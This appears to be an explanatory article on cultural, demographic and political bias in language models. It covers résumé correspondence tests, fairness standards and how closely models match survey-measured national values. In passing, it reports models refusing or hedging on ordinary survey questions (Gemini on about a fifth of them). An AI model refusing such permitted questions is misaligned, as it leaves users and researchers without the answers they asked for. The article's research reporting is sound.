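# Cultural, stereotype and demographic bias in language models used for hiring, chat and politics

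## What counts as bias in a language model and how it is tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Employers use such models to sort job applications, people ask them for advice, and voters ask them political questions. Bias here means a systematic tilt toward or against some social groups, as when a screening tool advances white applicants more often than equally qualified Black ones, or a chatbot's moral views resemble those of one country far more than another's. Much of the testing for bias applies one of two older research methods to language models. Social scientists have sent employers matched fictitious job applications for decades, and survey researchers have long compared the values of different populations.

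### From text prediction to assistant

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of that text comes from the web. For example, Dolma, a published training set, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Patterns that are frequent in the text become frequent in the output, and web text covers some languages, places and points of view far better than others. The model at this stage is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions like it.

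Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, usually has several steps, as *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) explains. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers, then on judgements by people or other models about which of its own answers are better. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely, has since become the central step and the one that uses the most compute, according to *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026).

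Bias can enter a model during pretraining or post-training, and outside researchers can sometimes tell which. A few developers publish the base model, the finished assistant and the versions in between. *Represented but misread* (2026) used such releases from the OLMo and Apertus projects to follow the effect of post-training step by step. The leading companies do not release the base versions of their strongest models, so researchers can study only the finished assistants.

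An employer, a chatbot company and a voter can all use the same model, but the text they give it differs. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built a simple screener for teaching jobs. They gave a model the job requirements, an applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's interview, and asked for a short summary followed by a hiring score from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). Earlier screening software learned from an employer's past ratings of applicants. A language model can score applicants without any such ratings, which makes it easy to set up but makes its behavior harder to predict. In a chat, the input is whatever the user types, which may include a name, a dialect or a remark about religion. A political question may ask for facts, an opinion or advice on how to vote.

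### Values, stereotypes and treatment

Papers on bias in language models report at least three different things. The first is misaligned values, where a model's answers about religion, authority or family are closer to one population's than to another's. This includes political slant, a consistent tilt toward one side of political disputes. The second is stereotyped content, such as stories in which the engineers are always men. The third is unequal treatment, where a model gives different results to two applicants with the same record, or two users with the same question, because of who they appear to be. Evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. For example, a model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman could still score male and female nurses' résumés alike, and a model with balanced political answers could still score an applicant lower because of their name.

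Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language software and found "racial bias" used for quite separate behaviours. Some papers used it for software that placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, which concerns how text portrays a group. Others used it for abuse-detection software that rated tweets with features of African American English as more offensive, which concerns what happens to the people who write them.

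*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits Barocas and colleagues (2017) with distinguishing harms of allocation from harms of representation. Harms of allocation arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Harms of representation arise when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Some researchers add harms of quality of service, where the system works less well for certain users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about models that favour the knowledge of some cultures over others. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) collected measures used in AI ethics and found that many could count as evidence of more than one type of harm, so it classified each measure by the type its creators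 had in mind.

Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers throughout the literature treated representational findings as early warnings of allocational ones. Of the 146 papers, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique to measure or reduce it. Many of the rest measured something like word associations and cited hypothetical effects on résumé filtering.

Even a bias score measured on a hiring task can fail to predict who gets selected. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten models score résumés for four jobs. Each pool held eight candidates, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and only the top-ranked few were selected. They then checked whether common bias scores predicted which groups lost out. The difference between two groups' average scores, probably the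 most natural measure, was a very poor predictor, with a correlation of only 0.13 with the actual gap in selection. A measure based on ranking (how often a member of one group outranks a member of the other, minus the reverse) reached 0.86. The models were small and are now old, but the reason average scores failed has little to do with the models' age. When an employer picks one person, only the top rank matters, and two groups can have nearly equal averages while one of them takes most of the top places.

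### Measuring distance from a population

To study a model's values, researchers ask it questions that a polling organisation has already asked people. People in a population give different answers, so researchers compare the distribution of their answers with the model's. They get the model's distribution by asking it each question many times or by reading the probability it gives to each option. Cultural alignment is the closeness of a model's answers to those of people in a given country or group, and researchers measure it by how far apart the two distributions are.

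Suppose a population's answers split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". Model A's answers split 20, 50, 20 and 10 percent, and model B's split 20, 30, 20 and 30 percent. Total variation distance, a standard measure, is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. It is 0.2 for both models, even though the difference is a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" in model A and from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" in model B. Wasserstein distance multiplies each share by the number of steps it moves, which gives 0.2 for model A and 0.6 for model B.

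The result also depends on the task. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In one exercise, each model answered in its own words, as if it were a person in an interview, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. The base models came closer to the public's answers every time. By average Wasserstein distance, two of the three post-trained models did worse than a baseline that gives each option a quarter of the answers. In the other exercise, the researchers asked the models what percentage of the public chose each option, and the post-trained models were generally more accurate.

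A post-trained model can estimate public opinion fairly well and still not answer like the public. In the interview exercise, much of the distance between its answers and the public's came from repetition, since its replies resembled one another 8 to 14 times as much as the base model's did. A large distance may therefore mean that a model keeps giving the same answer where people disagree, which is a different fault from taking the opposite side. The distance also depends on which population serves as the reference, and choosing that population means deciding whose values a model ought to match. Some studies reduce the comparison further, to a single point on a cultural map that places countries on two axes calculated from ten survey questions.

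### The correspondence test

The obvious way to test for unequal treatment is to compare how often a system selects people from each group. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, does this with a four-fifths rule. A group whose selection rate is 80% or less of another group's raises concern about adverse impact, which means a markedly lower selection rate, whatever the intent. Gaebler and colleagues ran the comparison on 801 real applicants to a Texas school district. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants when only a score of 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and even a larger sample would not have shown whether the system treated the groups unequally, because the applicants in one group may really have been better qualified.

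A correspondence test removes that doubt by submitting applications that are identical except for a signal of identity, usually the name. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing names, pronouns and other details that indicated identity. To check that the signal was clear, they also asked the models to state the race and gender of the invented applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. This method suits language models better than human recruiters, because a recruiter would notice the same résumé under two names, while a model that handles each application separately has no access to the other version.

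In a hypothetical test, a language model screens 1,000 pairs of résumés. The résumés in each pair are identical except for the name, which is typically white on one and typically Black on the other. The model decides whether to advance each applicant to an interview.

| | Black-named applicant advances | Black-named applicant does not |
|---|---|---|
| **White-named applicant advances** | 300 | 40 |
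| **White-named applicant does not** | 20 | 640 |

The model advances 340 of the white-named applicants (34%) and 320 of the Black-named ones (32%). The callback gap, the difference between the two shares, is 2 percentage points. Both applicants get the same result in 940 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the 60 discordant pairs, in which the model advances only one applicant. The different results in those pairs can only be due to the name or to randomness in the model's output.

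McNemar's test assesses whether the gap could be due to chance. If the name had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name, so the 60 pairs should split close to 30 and 30. The test measures how far the actual split departs from that. The statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of pairs that favour the white name, *c* is the number that favour the Black name, and the 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. Here that is (|40 − 20| − 1)² / 60 = 361 / 60, or about 6.0. If the name had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, so the gap is significant at the usual level. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this formula to audit fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*.

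The gap measures the net difference in outcomes between the groups, while the statistic tests whether chance could explain that difference. If the discordant pairs had split 400 to 380, the gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would drop to about 0.5 and we could not rule out chance. A split of 40 to 40 would give a gap of zero, even though the model had decided differently for two people with the same record in 80 cases.

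Name-swapping tests can miss bias that depends on other clues. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a screener that deletes names and pronouns before it reads an application. It would pass a name-swapping test perfectly but could still penalise a group, since the models they tested could often infer an applicant's race and gender from what remained. Adding more clues to the test makes it harder to tell which of them caused a gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave each version of a résumé a name, a title, pronouns and a few descriptive words typical of the gender ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women), and models estimated higher salaries for the male versions. When the researchers varied the descriptive wording separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for only about a third to three fifths of the gap, in the cases where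 they had a detectable effect at all, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

### What the same test shows about human employers

Claims that a model is more or less biased than people usually rest on two American field experiments. In one of them, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names in reply to about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. They estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight additional years of experience would. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names.

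Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks within each advertisement, and the employers who favoured one group correspond to the discordant pairs in a model test. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Of the others, 111 favoured the white applicants and 46 the Black ones. McNemar's statistic for that split is about 26, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged two limits, which also apply to tests on models. They measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, and they signalled race only through names, which some employers may not have noticed.

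Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the country's largest companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

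Comparing a model with these figures requires separating percentage-point gaps from relative ones. Callbacks were rare in the earlier experiment, so a gap of 3.2 points meant a 50% advantage for white names. In the later one, employers contacted nearly a quarter of all applicants, so a gap of 2.1 points meant an advantage of only 9%. Papers also use different benchmarks. Gao and colleagues compare their models with a gap of 1.6 points, which they attribute to Kline and colleagues after adjustment for employer and occupation, while that experiment's headline figure is 2.1. A model with a 2-point gap looks worse than human employers by the 1.6-point benchmark and about the same by the 2.1-point one.

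## Three explanations of the findings and three standards of fairness

Researchers explain the results of bias tests in three main ways. Some think models inherit discrimination from the text they learn from. Others think post-training has removed that bias, or has overcorrected so that models now favour women and minorities. A third group thinks much of the measured bias comes from the tests.

### Inheritance from text

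The argument that models inherit bias from their training text predates chatbots. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. The software places the points using only a large body of web text, putting words that occur in similar contexts close together. If writers mention nurses mostly alongside women, "nurse" ends up near the words for women. The same process puts flowers near pleasant words and insects near unpleasant ones.

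In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), Narayanan argued that the software has no good way to tell a prejudice from a fact about the labour market or a harmless association, because all three are regularities in how people write. Any system that learns language well enough will therefore learn its prejudices too, and removing the associations would also remove meaning. Narayanan proposed leaving the knowledge in place and controlling how a system acts on it.

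Developers of language models try to control racial prejudice by filtering openly racist text out of the training data and rewarding inoffensive answers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, argue that these steps remove only the prejudice that people recognise. Far more people notice an insult to Black Americans than notice when a model gives a lower assessment to someone who writes in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. Common sets of human ratings contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the dialect and of standard English alike, so that prejudice remains. The result is covert bias, in which a model describes Black people favourably when asked about them but judges an individual more harshly for writing in the dialect.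 Hofmann and colleagues see a parallel with American society after the civil rights movement, when open racism became unacceptable but many people who reported positive attitudes still acted in ways that kept racial inequality in place.

### Correction by post-training

Gao and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining gave models the old preference for white applicants, that post-training then pushed them into favouring names typical of minorities, and that better techniques later brought them back toward neutral. Training could overshoot because raters judge answers one or two at a time. They mark down an answer that disparages women or Black people, but they cannot see whether a model's decisions over thousands of cases have reached parity or gone beyond it.

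Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, lists several ways a tilt could enter a model. Companies may recruit raters from a narrow part of the population or give them guidelines that reflect one moral outlook. A favourable association that a model learns in one context may spread to unrelated ones. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, which can pass on a tilt and strengthen it. The hidden instructions that a company places before each user's message may also contain assumptions about fairness.

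*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) also lists pretraining as a possible cause. Much of the text used in pretraining comes from the media and universities. If that text stresses redress for past injustice, a model could learn a preference for women or minorities directly from it. A preference for women therefore does not by itself show that post-training caused it, and the paper leaves the cause open.

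### Effects of the test itself

Surveys of values work on people because a person's answers are fairly consistent. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that researchers have assumed the same of models without checking. They identify three assumptions. Stability means that a model's answers do not depend on trivial features of the test. Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture would.

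If these assumptions fail, a measured preference may come largely from the question format. Suppose a test asks a model whether to save lives in one country or another and offers no neutral option. The answers will yield a ranking of countries even if the model would have chosen "no preference" every time. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, add that each answer mixes random variation, sensitivity to wording and any real cultural signal, so a difference between two models means little unless it exceeds the noise.

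The objection applies to hiring tests too. If a model tends to choose whichever candidate comes first, a test that always lists the man first will show a preference for men. This does not mean that models are free of bias, and Khan and colleagues say their work does not show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Newer models | Reworded prompts | Indirect cues such as dialect |
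|---|---|---|---|
| **Inheritance** | Open bias fades, covert bias persists or grows | Bias keeps its direction | Bias appears even where direct questions and names show none |
| **Correction** | Bias shrinks, or reverses and then shrinks | The new direction holds | Equal or favourable treatment wherever the model can recognise the group |
| **Test effects** | No steady trend | Size and even direction change | Results as unstable as with direct cues |

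Hofmann and colleagues come closest to an explicit forecast. They warn that as models grow and are trained more on human ratings, covert prejudice could rise while open prejudice falls, and that developers could wrongly conclude the problem is solved. The other entries follow from the arguments, and people who hold these views might qualify them.

A recent model that treats Black-named and white-named applicants alike fits both inheritance and correction, because under both explanations training would have addressed the cues that developers know about. The two explanations differ on cues that developers overlook, such as dialect. If dialect no longer lowered a new model's assessments, that would be evidence against the claim that covert bias survives training. Correction also implies that a base model should show the old bias more strongly than the assistant built from it, which researchers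 can check where a developer publishes both. Researchers can check for test effects by repeating an experiment with different wording, answer options and order of candidates. If a gap keeps its direction throughout, the format is unlikely to explain it.

The explanations can all be true of one model. Post-training could lead it to favour applicants with Black names while it still marked down applicants who write in dialect, and the size of both effects could depend on the prompt. Rozado's hiring study found a similar mixture. The models preferred women overall, which fits correction in post-training, but the preference was stronger in occupations with more women, which fits inherited stereotypes. Most models also favoured the candidate listed first, which has nothing to do with gender. On cultural values, Nguyen and Ahmad found the same Western tilt as earlier researchers, but considered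 any single model's exact position too noisy to interpret.

### What makes a difference unfair

Explaining a bias does not settle whether it is wrong. Narayanan uses "bias" in a morally neutral sense, which includes associating insects with unpleasantness. Blodgett and colleagues argue that research on bias cannot be neutral, because it involves judging some behaviour to be harmful. Yet 32% of the papers they surveyed had no apparent moral motive, often because their concern was accuracy, and another 16% gave only a vague motive or none. Even papers with a clear motive often failed to explain which behaviour was harmful, how, and to whom. One warned that hiring aids might perpetuate "problematic biases" but did not specify them. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state the harm and the values behind their judgement, and to learn from the people the software affects. They also want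 researchers to treat demeaning portrayals as harmful in themselves, whether or not they lead to unfair decisions.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem persisted after that survey. It reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models, and more than half did not specify whether a model's output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. If a model usually describes nurses as women, for instance, such a benchmark records the association but does not establish whether it is accurate or prejudiced.

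Researchers and critics use at least three standards of fairness. The first, identical treatment, requires that a result stay the same when only the person's group changes. Name-swapping tests check this. The second, comparable outcomes, requires that similar shares of each group receive a benefit, as in the four-fifths rule. The third, adaptation, requires that a system take a person's culture or circumstances into account where these matter.

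A hypothetical clothing shop shows why a system may be unable to meet all three standards. The shop bans head coverings at work and uses a model to screen 100 Muslim and 100 non-Muslim applicants. The shop asks for a year of retail experience, which 40 of the Muslim applicants and 60 of the non-Muslim applicants have. Among those with the experience, 10 Muslim women intend to wear a hijab and 5 non-Muslim applicants intend to wear a baseball cap.

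| Policy | Muslim applicants who advance | Others who advance | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical treatment:** same requirements for all | 30 | 55 | 55% |
| **Comparable outcomes:** less experience required of Muslim applicants, ban unchanged | 55 | 55 | 100% |
| **Adaptation:** hijab exempt from the ban | 40 | 55 | 73% |

Identical requirements leave the Muslim applicants far below the four-fifths threshold. Asking them for less experience evens out the selection rates, but a Muslim applicant with six months in retail may advance while another applicant with the same record does not. The shop also still turns away every woman who wears a hijab. Exempting the hijab helps those ten women, but the ban still applies to other head coverings, and the ratio stays below 80% because the difference in experience remains. American law points toward the exemption here, since it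 requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

Comparable outcomes can also mean several conflicting things. Rozado notes that error measures conflict when the share of qualified people differs between groups. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another are qualified, and a screener passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but 86% of the people it passes from the first group are qualified (48 of 56), compared with 73% from the second (32 of 44). Unless the screener is perfect, equalising one measure will leave another unequal.

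### Difference awareness and the reply from equal treatment

Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring group differences can be an error. They use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to treat groups differently where the situation warrants it. For example, the compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men and not women, and the plausibility of a religious minority's asylum claim depends on whether that group faces persecution in the country concerned. Of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They also cite the pictures of racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini generated. Critics of "woke AI", the target of a 2025 US executive order, treat such images as evidence that developers have gone too far in promoting diversity. Wang and colleagues see them as a failure to recognise a real difference between groups.

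To measure the ability, they wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions, 16,000 in all. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. They score each model in two ways:

- Difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction.
- Contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated the same).

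The second score penalizes models that distinguish between groups even when they shouldn't. On a set with 1,000 questions of each type, a model that picked the right group on every question of the first type, but also picked a group on every question of the second, would score 1 for difference awareness and only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had almost perfect scores on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either of the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answered that neither sex was once they were told to be fair. Newer models may do better, but a benchmark that rewards identical answers will still fail to detect this kind of mistake.

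The argument is strongest for the four sets that cover questions of fact and law, since the other four of the eight depend on values. In one of those four, the model must say whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black or white Americans in a particular occupation. The answer "no additional effort is needed for either group" is scored as wrong where Black Americans are underrepresented, but an opponent of affirmative action would call it correct. Wang and colleagues accept that people may hold other values, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and not to average across them.

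Defenders of equal treatment can accept the factual examples, because a model that explains the draft correctly has not treated anyone unfairly. They object to different treatment in decisions about people, because applicants compete as individuals and a group's average or history is weak evidence about any one member's record. Gao and colleagues hold that a screener fails a basic requirement if it systematically favours any group, and Rozado counts equal treatment among fundamental human rights. A model allowed to treat groups differently could also do so wrongly, in ways that a rejected applicant would never see. Wang and colleagues concede that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination, and they found that prompts encouraging difference awareness also led models to make more distinctions where none was justified.

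Rozado recommends removing names and other signs of identity before a model compares candidates, while still monitoring results by group in case indirect cues remain. That would stop a screener from favouring a name, but in the clothing shop the model could no longer tell a hijab from a baseball cap, so it could not grant the exemption that the law may require.

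## Whose cultural values the models express

When a prompt doesn't mention a country, language models answer questions about values much as people in rich, secular Western countries do. The best-known evidence is based on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a chart that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed to compare societies.

### The cultural map

The map uses ten items from the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981, and its European counterpart. Eight are single questions about how happy people are, whether they trust others, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The other two are small indexes, one of the national goals people put first, such as keeping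 order or protecting free speech, and one of the qualities they want children to learn, such as independence or obedience.

Answers to these questions tend to go together. For example, people who consider God very important are also more likely to reject abortion. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the combinations of answers that capture the most variation between people, and the first two become the axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the answers.

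To place a model on the map, researchers put the same questions to it and run its answers through the same formula. They then measure the straight-line distance to each country:

*d* = √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²)

A model at (2, 1) and a country at (−1, −1) would be √(9 + 4), or about 3.6, apart.

### Where the models fall

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues compared the cultural values expressed by five of OpenAI's GPT models, released between 2020 and 2024, with those of 107 countries and territories. They told each model that it was an average human being answering a survey, repeated the questions with nine other wordings, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew it. GPT-4o, the newest model, was at a distance of 0.20 from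 Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands, and both were farthest from Jordan.

All five models leaned toward self-expression by similar amounts. Their positions on the vertical axis rose and fell between versions without a trend. Nguyen and Ahmad's warning about noise applies to these exact positions, so whether Finland or Andorra came first matters little. The difference of nearly four units between Finland and Jordan is harder to attribute to noise.

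The study could not establish what caused the tilt. Web text, English prompts and an American development team could all push a model in the same direction, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained the later versions. Tao and colleagues suspect that human ratings made GPT-3.5-turbo's answers more secular than GPT-3's, but they could not test this.

The result might also have been peculiar to OpenAI, to English or to those ten questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) varied all three, testing ten models from American, French and Chinese companies on 63 questions in 11 languages, with each language standing for one country. One version of the prompt was in the local language and asked for a human's point of view without naming a country. The study then correlated the models' answers to 23 of the questions with the average answers in each country. A correlation near 1 means the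 two sets of answers were high and low on the same questions.

| Country | Average correlation with the models' answers |
|---|---|
| Germany | 0.75 |
| United States | 0.73 |
| Netherlands | 0.71 |
| Japan | 0.68 |
| Brazil | 0.35 |
| Russia | 0.32 |
| China | 0.28 |
| Iran | 0.20 |
| Turkey | 0.17 |
| Egypt | 0.14 |
| India | 0.10 |

The Chinese models showed much the same pattern as the American ones. Japan's place at the top is less surprising given that Japanese people's answers to these questions resemble those of Germans.

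Most of the models' answers were moderate. On economic questions, such as whether competition is good or harmful, their averages were within one point of people's on a ten-point scale. The widest gap was on whether homosexuality is justifiable, which the models rated 8.71 out of 10 and people rated 4.64. For Turkey, the figures were 7.87 and 2.08. The models were also more accepting of abortion and casual sex than people were, but slightly less accepting of suicide. The Western tilt therefore varies by topic, and a test with many questions about sex and family will show more of it than a test about the economy.

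### Why fluency does not bring local values

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that do better on language tests also come closer to local opinion, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they asked each model to imagine surveying random people about a topic and to write down the replies. A second model sorted the replies into those for and against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in real surveys.

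Among Google's Gemma models, which range from 2 to 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the more capable models were closer to local opinion in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. The more capable ones were further from local opinion in Dutch, and there was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese. When writing in Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion. Three did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

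Questions of opinion, unlike most language-test questions, have no right answer that a model can learn from anyone who writes the language or carry over from English. Much post-training uses English text and American raters, so a model could learn a way of responding to moral questions there and then express it in fluent Danish. Rystrøm and colleagues reasoned that Danish and Dutch prompts should bring out local views if values came from pretraining text, and American views if they came from post-training in English. The results were too mixed to decide between the two. They raise the possibility that better language skills may help a weak model understand the question but make little difference above some threshold. The strongest predictor of a good match with real survey results was consistency, since a model whose simulated survey came out differently each time could not match a real one.

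English prompts may even bring out differences between countries better than prompts in the local language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also checked whether the models' answers to a question rose and fell from country to country as people's answers do. On World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 when the prompt was just switched to the local language, 0.44 when an English prompt asked for the view of, say, a Turkish person, and 0.38 when the same request was made in the local language.

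A model built in a particular country does not necessarily match that country's values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey answers from three countries and found that none of the models favoured its home country. Qwen3-4B, the Chinese model, matched Chinese respondents less closely than any of the models matched respondents from the other two countries. This may be partly because it was the smallest of the three models.

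### Differences within countries

A national average hides which people in a country a model resembles. At Ghent University, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people who took the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and two of the ten were a single Mistral model at different reasoning settings. The researchers put each question to a model 20 times in English, took its most frequent answer and compared that with every respondent's:

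score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a person chose 2 on a five-point scale and the model chose 4, the score would be 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaging over the questions gives one score for each pair of person and model.

The models agreed more with people who had more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. The gap in agreement was 0.039 between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income, 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.090 between Sweden and Bulgaria, the best and worst matched countries. On questions with a scale from 0 to 10, a gap of 0.09 amounts to about one step per question, so the differences are modest, though they recur across most models. Not all of them follow class lines, since the models agreed more with people on farms and in the countryside than with people in big cities. The religious gap may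 come largely from questions about gay rights and gender equality, where most models either refused to answer or supported equal rights.

Wightman and colleagues tested whether Sweden matches the models better simply because more of its people have the characteristics that go with a high score. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, and the differences between countries barely shrank. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well a model matched individuals, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined. Together, country and these characteristics explained as much as 43% for one model. However, country explained much less for most models on the 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much a person resembles someone who values a certain trait,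 so whether the tilt looks national or social depends partly on which questions researchers count as values.

A model can get a high overall score without representing people well. An answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's, so a model can score well by not taking a position. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score (0.745), was one of two models that tended to choose the middle.

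### Asking a model to answer as someone else

The simplest correction is cultural prompting, telling a model to answer as a person from a named country would. Tao and colleagues repeated their test for each country, telling the model, for example, that it was a human being born and living in Thailand. The table gives GPT-4o's distance from several places with and without the instruction.

| | Without cultural prompting | With cultural prompting |
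|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

The instruction brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries and GPT-4-turbo closer to 81%. It helped the two oldest models less. The remaining average distance of 1.57 is considerable, roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

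GPT-4o's default answers were already very close to those of real Finns, so it is unsurprising that the instruction made them somewhat less accurate. But with the instruction, its "Finnish" answers were as far from real Finnish ones as its default answers were from the average country's. For Taiwan, the default answers were a middling distance from real ones, and the instruction moved them much further away.

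Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also leave its default values largely unchanged. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, answers requested in English from an Indian person's perspective correlated 0.72 with Americans' answers and only 0.20 with Indians'. Sometimes the instruction produced caricature. When asked about an ideal job from a Dutch person's point of view, Google's Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories.

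Some of these failures may come from the way researchers put the request. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four framings on 101 survey questions, covering 13 countries and seven languages. For Jordan they work like this:

- **Language only:** the question in Arabic, with no country named.
- **User's country:** "I am from Jordan", followed by the question.
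- **Role-play:** an instruction to answer as if the model were from Jordan.
- **Forecast:** a question about how someone from Jordan would answer.

They measured how far a model's plain English answer lay from the country's survey answers, and subtracted the distance that remained under each framing. A positive number means the framing brought the model closer to the survey answers. All distances run from 0 to 1.

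| Framing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Role-play | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Forecast | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which naming the country helped about equally in all three forms. For GPT-5.4, forecasting cut the original distance of 0.343 by about a fifth. Gemini's slightly higher figure covers fewer questions, because Gemini hedged or refused on about a fifth of them. No model could have reached a distance of zero, since each gave one answer per question and people in every country disagree. Tao and colleagues' cultural prompting is a form of role-play, so their results may understate what models know about other countries.

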